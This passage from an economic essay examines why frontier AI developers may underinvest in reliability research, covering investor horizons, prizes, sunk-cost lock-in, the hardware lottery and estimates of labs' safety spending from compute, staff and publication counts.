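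Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, applied this reasoning to the Covid-19 pandemic, comparing vaccines with treatments and new compounds with repurposed ones. High rewards attracted more firms, and the extra competition shifted effort towards inventions that were less promising but quicker to finish. AI offers high rewards too, but a few frontier developers with long research programmes may behave differently from a large number of new entrants.

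### How patient are AI investors?

Investors have been willing to wait for profits from AI companies. They funded OpenAI and Anthropic through years of losses, and the price they paid for Anthropic's shares at its listing depended heavily on profits expected far in the future.

Stein's model allows for this, because investors have little reason to look at the current earnings of a start-up whose main product may not exist yet. A money manager told him that analysts of technology start-ups joke, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." If the joke is accurate, frontier developers could come under more pressure over current earnings as they become profitable.

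Investors who ignore earnings must judge a company some other way. Aghion and Stein (2008) study companies that must choose between faster growth and higher profit margins, while investors change how much weight they give to each. If investors look mainly at growth, managers have a reason to put it ahead of other goals. In AI, investors can easily follow sales, new releases and benchmark scores, but a drop in rare failures may not affect any of these for years. Shareholders could therefore accept a decade of losses to gain capability and still object to a two-year delay for verification.

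Any reluctance among investors to wait for reliability research matters less for errors that customers notice, because fixing those errors quickly raises sales. Patient investors could also help reliability indirectly, since a company that doesn't need quick profits can afford reliability research alongside its other research. Investors' willingness to fund losses is strong evidence that they aren't impatient in general, but weak evidence that they would wait for reliability research.

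In 2015, the economist Shai Bernstein studied how going public affects research by comparing companies that went public with others that filed to do so and then withdrew. Weaker companies may be more likely to withdraw, so he used swings in the Nasdaq index after filing, which affected companies' decisions for reasons unrelated to their research. After going public, companies produced less-cited patents, lost some of their best inventors, and acquired more innovations from outside. Budish and colleagues point out that Bernstein did not directly measure how long the research took to reach the market. The decline in citations may have had more to do with departing inventors than with shorter horizons.

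In Stein's model, the pressure on managers to impress outsiders depends on how much they need a high share price now. Anthropic's listing increases that need by letting managers and staff sell their shares on a public market, but the company has enough cash to fund a long project without selling new shares. Stein also suggests that well-informed investors reduce the pressure. Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic and run its models for their own customers, may understand its research better than ordinary shareholders do. But they also profit when Anthropic buys more computing power, which may affect the kind of research they prefer.

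Ownership and control can protect slow projects too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and gained the power to choose a majority of its directors. OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit foundation. Google DeepMind has no shares of its own and relies on its parent company, Alphabet, which can fund long projects from its advertising profits.

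### Prizes, purchase commitments and shorter waits

A prize is an expensive way to influence an impatient company, because the company discounts the prize too. The developer using a 30% discount rate values the verification method at about $33 million less than the refund tool. A grant of $33 million at the start would close the gap if the developer had to spend it on the method. A prize paid on completion six years later would have to be $157 million. At a 10% discount rate, that prize would cost the government $89 million in today's money. If researchers could show a useful intermediate result after two years, a payment at that point would cost about $45 million in today's money.

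A prize still has the advantage that the government pays only for results. It also suits a developer mainly worried about rivals copying its method, since the winner keeps the prize money even if they do.

Even a large prize may draw developers to the wrong research. Bryan and Lemus argue that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it accounts for inventions that companies could have made but didn't, and that prizes and patents usually fail to do this. In an earlier version of their abstract, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), they warned that such policies may be worse than doing nothing. A prize for passing one reliability test could lead every developer to try the same approach. Hopenhayn and Squintani instead recommend subsidies for less profitable or less feasible lines of research, perhaps partly funded by levies on patent profits.

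An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product at an agreed price if someone develops it. For example, a public health service could promise to buy 100,000 subscriptions to the first agent that deletes records without permission less than once in 100,000 tasks, as measured by independent testers. This would guarantee demand, but officials would have to choose the test years in advance, and developers would have to trust future governments to pay.

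Vaccines provide the main precedent. In 2009, governments and the Gates Foundation backed a $1.5 billion commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers delivered them, but the vaccines were already close to market when the commitment began. *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, a critique of an earlier proposal, had argued that such commitments mainly lead large companies to test vaccines they have already discovered. It cites Amy Finkelstein's estimate that companies spend only 6 cents more a year on research in response to a permanent $1 increase in a vaccine's expected annual revenue. A similar commitment for AI might persuade developers to finish and share methods they have set aside, but it would probably do less to produce new ones.

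Researchers could also shorten the wait by finding an equivalent of the surrogate endpoint, such as a week-long test that predicts how an agent will behave over years of use. Developers would then know sooner which methods work, and investors would see progress before sales rose. Budish and colleagues cite the Framingham Heart Study, a federally funded project that followed people for decades and identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease. Drug companies could then test new treatments by measuring these instead of waiting for heart attacks. The study's findings were close to a public good, so no single company had much reason to pay for them.

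A poor surrogate can misdirect research. Prostate cancer tends to raise blood levels of a protein called PSA, but a drug that lowers PSA may not help patients live longer. A reliability benchmark could misdirect developers in the same way if higher scores on it did not lead to fewer failures in use.

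## Sunk costs and lock-in to scaling

The last premise of the underinvestment argument is that the enormous sums developers have already spent on chips and data centres tie them to scaling. One reason to doubt this is that, in standard economics, a firm should ignore sunk costs and compare only what each option will cost and earn from now on.

Suppose a developer has spent $10 billion on a cluster of linked chips and now has enough staff for only one of two projects. More scaling would cost another $2 billion and return $3 billion. A new approach to reliability would cost another $2.5 billion and return $4 billion.

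| $ billion | More scaling | Reliability approach on the same cluster | Reliability approach with $1 billion of new equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New spending | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Return | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Net gain | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The $10 billion has already been spent whichever project the developer chooses, so it doesn't appear in the table. The developer should switch if the reliability approach runs on the cluster it already owns, but stay with scaling if switching also requires $1 billion of new equipment.

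In that second case, the earlier purchase still influences the choice, an effect called lock-in. If the developer had owned no equipment, and equipment for either approach had cost the same, the reliability approach would have been worth $500 million more than scaling. Because the developer already owns equipment for scaling only, scaling is now worth $500 million more.

Lock-in isn't automatically a market failure, because society would have to pay for the new equipment too. But suppose the reliability approach would also be worth $1.2 billion to rivals and the public, while scaling would be worth nothing to them. Society would gain $1.7 billion from the switch and only $1 billion from more scaling, yet the developer would stay with scaling. If the developer hadn't needed new equipment, it would have switched for its own profit, and others would have benefited anyway.

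### What past spending leaves behind

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that reacting to sunk costs is often rational, because past spending can convey information, affect a reputation, or leave less money and time for other things. A developer's past spending also leaves it with equipment, skills and obligations.

Equipment locks a developer in only if it is worth much less to anyone else. If the developer in the example could rent out its idle cluster for $600 million after switching, the switch would be worth $1.1 billion and the developer should make it. AI chips are currently easy to rent out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, and part of Colossus 2, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

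Skills and software are harder to transfer. Engineers who can keep a training run going across 100,000 chips may need years to become equally good at formal logic, and code written for one kind of chip may run badly on another.

A developer that has contracted to pay for computing over many years owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, so using it costs almost nothing extra. This favours any work that needs a lot of computing.

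Debt can stop a firm from funding good projects of any kind, as the economist Stewart Myers showed in 1977. Suppose a developer owes $12 billion, and its business will be worth only $11 billion. If its owners put $2.5 billion into a project that raised the value of the business to $14 billion, they would have only $2 billion left after repaying the lenders. They would therefore refuse the project, even though it would add $500 million more in value than it cost. This problem affects only firms that might fail to repay their lenders, and Anthropic has enough cash to be far from that point.

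A firm that stays with scaling for any of these reasons may be reasoning correctly, even if society would gain from a switch. But a manager who stays with it to defend an earlier decision is making a mistake.

### Do managers throw good money after bad?

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play executives dividing a company's research money. Those who had personally chosen an investment that then did badly committed the most money to it in the next round, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment.

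Later experiments give Staw's result mixed support. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the exercise with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the usual sunk-cost bias when participants imagined the decision. With real money at stake, the bias reversed, and people who had invested more at first were less likely to continue.

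The best evidence on sunk costs in companies comes from *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025). Guenzel studied American takeovers in which the buyer agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between the agreement and completion, the buyer paid more for reasons unrelated to the business it was buying. Buyers that had paid more were less likely to sell the business later. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of these price shocks reduced the rate of sales by 8–9%. The effect shrank by 30–50% once the chief executive who had made the purchase left.

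Guenzel also found a stronger effect in companies with easy access to money and a weaker one in large companies. Frontier developers are both large and well funded, so his results don't clearly predict how prone they are to this error. Several of the leaders who made the original bet on scaling are still in charge. But even if they behaved like Guenzel's executives, the error would modestly delay some changes of direction, which couldn't explain why a whole industry spends more each year.

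### How much developers have spent and promised

Epoch AI estimated in May that worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is almost 1% of the world's output. The spending now takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction.

| | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending on computing | $50 billion a year, three times the 2025 figure | Planned for 2026 |
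| Anthropic's spending on computing | About $6 billion a quarter, twice the previous quarter's figure | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments | About $895 billion | Late 2026 |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI, which took OpenAI's figure from testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. The last row is the total from Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic would take about 37 years to spend that much on computing at its mid-2026 rate, so it has evidently committed to increasing its spending.

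OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so other companies owe much of the debt that financed it. Oracle, which supplies OpenAI, sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025. Meta builds its own data centres, and it sold $30 billion of bonds the following month. A cloud company with debts needs customers for its chips, but it earns the same rent whether a customer trains a larger model or tests an existing one.

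Chips also lose value quickly. In January 2025 Amazon began depreciating some of its servers over five years instead of six, citing the pace of change in AI, while Meta lengthened its own period to five and a half years. Over five years, a $10 billion cluster loses $2 billion of book value a year. Book value shouldn't affect the decision to switch. If the cluster has a book value of $4 billion after three years but would sell for at most $1 billion, the owner gives up only that $1 billion by keeping it.

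The short life of hardware and the rapid growth in capacity weaken the case that old hardware locks developers into scaling. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old. Sunk costs can explain why a company keeps using old chips, but not why it spends new money to triple its capacity. Long contracts could become a stronger constraint, since a company may have to honour them after it has changed its mind about scaling.

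### Path dependence

Lock-in can also affect a whole industry. David (1985) used the keyboard as his example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Offices bought QWERTY typewriters because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. David attributed the layout's survival to three conditions: the equipment and the typists' skills had to match, each new user made the standard cheaper for the rest, and retraining was costly. Economists call an outcome path dependent when early events shape it in this way.

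Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled a choice between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. These invented figures show how a worse one can win:

| Earlier projects using the same approach | Gain from one more scaling project | Gain from one more project with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $4 million |
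| 3 | $13 million | $13 million |
| 6 | $16 million | $22 million |
| 9 | $19 million | $31 million |

A firm choosing its first project prefers scaling, which makes scaling even more attractive to the next firm. Yet ten scaling projects would earn a total of $145 million, compared with $175 million for ten projects using the alternative. Arthur observed in a 1983 working paper that the overall result can be inefficient even when every individual choice is rational.

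He also found that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo lock-in. At the start, a $6 million subsidy would make the alternative as attractive as scaling. After ten scaling projects, it would take $16 million, because scaling would have improved and the alternative would not. Expectations can make lock-in worse, since engineers will learn the technology they expect everyone to use.

A single developer planning all ten projects would choose the alternative if it knew these figures and could keep what it learned. Frontier developers are large enough to plan this way. But the alternative earns less than scaling in the first few projects, so if rivals can copy the lessons, each developer would rather let another carry out those projects.

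Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the keyboard story in 1990. They argued that the evidence for a faster layout was weak, and that August Dvorak, who had designed and patented the main alternative, had been involved in some of the tests that favoured it. In 1995 they argued more generally that an outcome may depend on history without being inefficient, and that a choice that looks bad in hindsight may have been the best one given what people knew. They saw a market failure only where people could have known of a better and feasible path at the time and still didn't take it. They doubted this happened often, because anyone who sees a better technology can profit by promoting it.

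Replying to critics of path dependence, David acknowledged that its economic importance is hard to assess. To assess it, an economist has to say what would have happened otherwise and compare whole paths instead of end points. In the table, the alternative eventually earns far more, but its users must first accept three projects that earn less.

Lock-in may be weaker in AI than in railways. As the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains, a track gauge becomes more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it. AI models with different internal designs can easily exchange text and use the same tools, so customers don't need their suppliers to share a design. Any lock-in in AI is more likely to come from chips, software and training.

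### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had the main training method by the 1980s, but deep networks became practical at scale only when researchers ran them on graphics chips built for video games.

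A new design that needs only a fifth of the calculations of a standard model would still take twice as long to train if today's chips performed those calculations at a tenth of the speed. A researcher comparing the two on those chips would conclude that the new design is worse, even though it would be five times as fast on chips that suited both equally. Hooker's modern example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that relied on operations AI chips handled poorly. She warns that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to explore unusual ideas.

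The AI chip market is concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The report counted 87 notable models from companies in 2025 and one from universities, so few large projects now start outside the industry.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to generative AI but adds that progress may be faster when everyone uses the same hardware, because researchers concentrate on ideas they can test immediately. Its example of a neglected idea is text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. Google demonstrated a text-diffusion model in May 2025, so existing chips have not prevented work on that idea.

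### Spending to keep rivals out

A developer might also prefer scaling because its expense keeps rivals out. In his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist John Sutton explained why some industries have only a few large firms no matter how big the market gets. If customers respond to advertising or research, leading firms spend more on these as the market grows, and newcomers have to match them. Avinash Dixit and others showed that a firm may overinvest to deter rivals from entering.

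Suppose developers share $12 billion a year in profits before paying for training. If a competitive model costs $1 billion a year to develop, twelve equal developers can break even. If the leaders raise that cost to $4 billion, only three can break even. Part of the survivors' return on scaling is then profit that the excluded rivals would have made, which is not a gain to society.

Reliability research could deter rivals too, if it were expensive and its results stayed secret. A verification method that others can copy doesn't deter them, because they can enter without paying to develop it. This difference would give developers another reason to prefer scaling. The evidence that they scale to deter rivals is thin, though, since larger models also attract customers, and DeepSeek's rapid progress suggests that rivals can enter for less than the leaders spend.

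### Most reliability research uses the same chips

The lock-in argument fits most current reliability research poorly. Developers train models for better calibration, test agents thousands of times and study how models work internally on the same kinds of chips that they use for scaling. Reliability research and scaling also require many of the same engineering skills, and developers can use their existing software for both.

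A large cluster can therefore make reliability research cheaper. Suppose a project needs 10 million hours of chip time, at a rental price of $3 an hour. An outside laboratory would pay $30 million, while a developer with spare capacity under a fixed contract could do the work at almost no additional cost. Spare capacity is probably rare now, since Epoch AI describes supply as tight and reports that hourly prices have risen by about 30% this year. A developer without spare capacity would have to give up other uses of its chips, but that is an ordinary opportunity cost and has nothing to do with lock-in.

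### The dispute over other architectures

Lock-in is more plausible for reliability research that would replace today's models with a different kind of system. Carchidi doubts that machine learning can meet the standards of safety-critical work without changing so much that it becomes a new paradigm. He wants systems that are accurate and always give the same output for the same input. Neuro-symbolic systems might come closer to this because their explicit rules are easier to inspect. But symbolic reasoning often involves many branching steps, whereas AI chips are best at doing huge numbers of similar calculations at once.

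Carchidi also says that since about 2023, customers have had to rearrange their work around models whose limits they poorly understand. If a hospital has hired people to check a model's answers and rewritten its procedures, a new kind of system might make that investment worthless. He cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who says that drones had 30 years of sustained military development, while companies commercialised generative AI without a comparable period of testing and learning from failure.

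The main reply is that developers choose scaling because it has kept working. Computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods able to use more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge in chess, Go, speech and vision. Symbolic AI also attracted heavy investment in the 1980s and disappointed its backers.

This reply is stronger for capability than for reliability, because some reliability properties in Rabanser and colleagues' tests did not improve along with accuracy. The record is also not a full answer to Hooker's argument, since methods that suit the available chips would keep winning even if another approach had more potential.

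Chips don't explain all the difficulty of the alternatives. Formal verification tools mostly run on cheap, plentiful ordinary processors, and their larger cost has been skilled labour. The proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, took around 20 person-years and was finished in 2009. Better language models could reduce that labour by writing proofs for a simple program to check. Google DeepMind has already combined the two approaches in mathematics with AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, which pairs a language model with a symbolic reasoning engine. Past investment in scaling evidently didn't prevent this work, but most office work lacks the exact problem statements found in geometry.

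### Lock-in or a good bet?

One test of lock-in is whether companies that start without a cluster also choose scaling. If established developers kept scaling only because of past purchases, newcomers would choose something else. xAI, founded in 2023, built its own giant data centres to train large neural networks, and DeepSeek took the same broad approach with fewer resources. This is good evidence against lock-in within individual companies, but weaker evidence against lock-in across the industry, because newcomers buy similar chips and hire people with similar training.

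The timing of a switch would also help show what had been holding a developer back. If it was equipment or contracts, the developer should switch when the chips wear out or the contracts end. If the developer switches only after a new chief executive arrives, and nothing else has changed, escalation of commitment is a better explanation.

A slowdown in computing growth could provide a harder test for lock-in. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading developers' computing power can no longer grow faster than the world's supply, quadrupling it each year would require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this unsustainable without a dramatic economic transformation. Each further gain from scaling would then cost more. Developers that had chosen scaling for its expected returns should move money to other approaches as the relative returns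 of those approaches rose. If they kept spending on scaling after its expected returns had fallen below those of a known alternative, lock-in would be a more likely explanation. Cheaper ways to improve today's models would complicate the comparison. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thanks to carefully selected training data.

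The most direct evidence would come from developing an alternative far enough to see how fast it improves. Its first results would be weak evidence, because scaling has had years of investment. In the table based on Arthur's model, the alternative starts at $4 million against scaling's $10 million, but it gains $3 million with each project while scaling gains $1 million. Researchers would need several rounds of work, on hardware that suits each approach, to detect such a difference in the rate of improvement. Carchidi's proposed neuro-symbolic programme might be enough to measure that rate in a few safety-critical uses, even if it couldn't produce a rival to the largest models.

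## What developers are known to spend on reliability research

No frontier developer is known to publish a budget for reliability research, or even for safety research, the broader category that also covers misuse and deliberate attacks. Such budgets would be the obvious place to check whether competition and impatient investors reduce spending on reliability research.

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's main cost headings are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Spending on safety or reliability is not listed separately under any of these. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, reports research and development as one total for the whole group.

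Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to look like a normal business, so its prospectus plays down how much it would give up for safety. A company may understate its safety spending in a document written to sell shares and overstate it in a speech about the dangers of AI.

Companies announce what they give to outside researchers. In December 2023, OpenAI and former Google CEO Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants for alignment research. Such grants are a poor guide to what a company spends on its own staff and chips, so most estimates rely on computing power, headcounts or publications.

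### Computing power

Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to estimate how Anthropic divided its computing costs in the first half of 2026.

| Use | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | At most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |
| Total | $8.95 billion | 100% |

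Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly report how they allocate computing power, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations. For research carried out by AI agents, the share was 12%.

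If 6% also applied to the $5.93 billion in the table, Anthropic spent about $360 million on computing for safety in six months, or 4% of its total computing bill. This estimate is rough because the sample week fell after the period in the accounts, and "internal use" may include work that Anthropic doesn't count as AI research. Safety's share would also be lower in a week when the company was training a very large model than in a week between training runs.

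Safety's share may be higher for agents because large training runs use a lot of computing power, most of which goes to the training itself rather than to agents doing research. If agents' research accounted for a quarter of all research computing, and 12% of that quarter went to safety, safety's share of the rest would have to be 4% for the average to be 6%.

Anthropic calls its estimates conservative. Soni explains in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company classified work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Anthropic also cautions, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing and that developers have no standard method for such measurements.

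Less is known about other developers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including roughly $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the rest went to research and training, and only a minority of that to the final training runs of released models. Experiments therefore used more computing power than those final runs, but outsiders can't tell how many of the experiments were about reliability. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a newer method for estimating how much computing power five developers use for research and for serving users. Dividing the research portion between capability and safety would require internal records.

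Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can compare a company's records with the number of chips it runs, but can't measure researchers' attention in the same way.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such an audit. Each company would log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and with what data, then classify the work and publish the totals. The audit is meant to verify a slowdown in capability research, so it mainly needs to separate that research from everything else. Dean and Larsen warn that a company could game the basic version, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. That might be good enough for capability research, which takes up 66% of computing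 in one of their examples. But if a company could misclassify 6% of its total computing, the error would be larger than Anthropic's estimated spending on safety.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

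The promised amount was less than 20% of OpenAI's future computing power. Suppose a company has secured 100 million chip-hours and sets aside 20 million for safety, 5 million in each of four years. If its total use is 50 million chip-hours in the first year and doubles every year after that, safety's share falls from 10% in the first year to 1.25% in the fourth, even though the company has kept its promise.

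OpenAI apparently did not keep this commitment. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that Superalignment never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over the alignment work, left in August for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined.

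The episode is a good reason to distrust spending promises that outsiders can't check. It is weaker evidence about how much OpenAI spent on reliability, because Superalignment was preparing for future systems that might cause a catastrophe. The pledge didn't cover the other teams that trained OpenAI's existing models to follow instructions and make fewer factual errors.

### Staff

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated headcount instead. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, concluded that everyone working on AI safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. She calls this estimate rough. She also writes that the money going into these jobs looks like "a rounding error" beside spending on capability.

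Former employees sometimes give figures for a single company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and about 16 remained. His count covered people who mainly worried about very powerful future systems. Including everyone who tested or corrected existing models would have raised it.

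Counting staff by job title can both understate and overstate the number of people doing reliability research. An engineer who trains a model to admit uncertainty may belong to the general training team, so a count of safety staff would miss them. Someone on a safeguards team may spend the day reviewing reports of abuse, which is necessary work but not research.

The choice of denominator also matters. If 300 people work on safety, they make up 10% of a company's 3,000 researchers but only 2% of all its 15,000 employees. Safety's share of staff may differ greatly from its share of spending. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million each, and spends $5 billion on computing for research. If 200 of them work on safety and use 6% of the computing power, safety accounts for 20% of the researchers but about 8% of the money, and a critic could accurately cite 6% while the company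 cites 20%.

### Publications

Researchers outside the companies have measured publications more thoroughly than staff or computing. Strauss and colleagues collected papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched a public database for terms such as "language model" and added papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They then used an AI model to identify papers about safety and reliability from their titles and abstracts, and about one in eight qualified. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

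On this measure, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. But the 16% mostly reflects Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which published much more than the other companies.

| Company | Papers on generative AI, adjusted for authorship | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
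| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |

OpenAI and Anthropic together account for only 8% of the companies' papers, so either could have a safety share far from the average without changing it much. Their work is influential, though. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. These totals are incomplete, since the data seem to lack an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations.

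Strauss and colleagues also found that company research was concentrating on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with a set of high-risk topics that included medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. The researchers argue that companies have the best data on how models fail in use but little incentive to publish results that could reduce sales or help someone sue them.

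The companies published almost as many papers as the universities on hallucinations, coding errors and factual mistakes (24 to 28), even though the universities published more than twice as many papers overall and more than six times as many on misinformation. Companies may take a relatively strong interest in these errors because paying customers notice them. The counts are small, though, and a keyword search would miss a paper on calibration that never mentioned hallucinations or factual errors.

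*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) compared the three best-known developers more directly. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, and had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. Since 2023, safety's estimated share had fallen markedly at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke concluded that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally.

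The samples are too small to rank the companies with much confidence. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying a single post would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke acknowledged that the confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. He also said that Anthropic's decline might only mean that its product teams had started to publish more.

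A commenter on a forum copy of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic posts much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. Another argued that the comparison was unfair to Google DeepMind because its many science papers lower safety's share of its output.

The same commenter raised a more serious problem, which is that developers often publish safety work but rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models. Suppose a developer completes 1,000 research projects, 100 of them on safety. If it publishes 60 of the safety projects and 90 of the others, safety makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its research. If it cuts the other publications from 90 to 30, safety's share rises to 67%, though the research hasn't changed. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies and universities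 published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, so this effect may distort comparisons over time.

### Ratings and outside testers

Finke considers the AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a much better guide than his own count. Independent experts grade companies on their safety frameworks, governance, handling of current harms and several other matters. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe.

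These grades don't measure spending. A company can improve its governance grade by publishing a whistleblower policy, which costs very little. It could also double its research on agents' everyday errors without much effect on its grade, especially if it kept the work secret.

Outside testers could check spending directly if companies let them see internal records. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR non-public data and access to its researchers so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

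ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's findings harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for keeping reliability spending secret, since a rival would learn little from knowing whether a company spends 6% or 10% of its research budget on it.

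Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measures such as how it allocates computing power. These evaluators could confirm a spending figure without revealing the projects behind it. But few organisations have the staff for such work, and even CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has a small budget. Evaluators who study spending also have less time to test models.

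### How the definition changes the answer

Even an auditor with full access would have to decide which projects count as reliability research. These invented figures show how much that decision could change the measured spending of a developer with a $1 billion research budget.

| Work | Cost ($ million) | Counted as verification | Counted as safety | Counted as anything that makes models safer or more dependable |
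|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for measuring rare failures and proving limits on them | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Interpretability and alignment | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Tests and filters for dangerous uses | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Training that raises both reliability and capability | 180 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Repairing faults in the developer's own products | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Other capability research | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
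| Share of budget | | 2% | 12% | 40% |

The broadest definition gives a share 20 times as high as the narrowest. The safety column resembles the definition that Anthropic used for its sample week, but it is a poor measure of reliability research. It includes filters that stop people from using a model to design weapons, which don't help a hospital that needs correct answers. It also leaves out training that improves models' calibration if it also makes them more capable.

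A developer could raise its safety share from 12% to 30% just by relabelling the $180 million of dual-purpose training as safety. Ren and colleagues' warning about presenting capability gains as safety progress applies to budgets as well as benchmarks.

Reliability spending on dual-purpose work should be measured as the amount beyond what the developer would have spent if it cared only about capability. Splitting the cost in half would be arbitrary. If the developer would have spent the whole $180 million anyway, it spent nothing extra on reliability, even though reliability improved. If it would have spent only $150 million, the other $30 million is spending on reliability. Outsiders can't observe what the developer would have done, and its managers may not know either.

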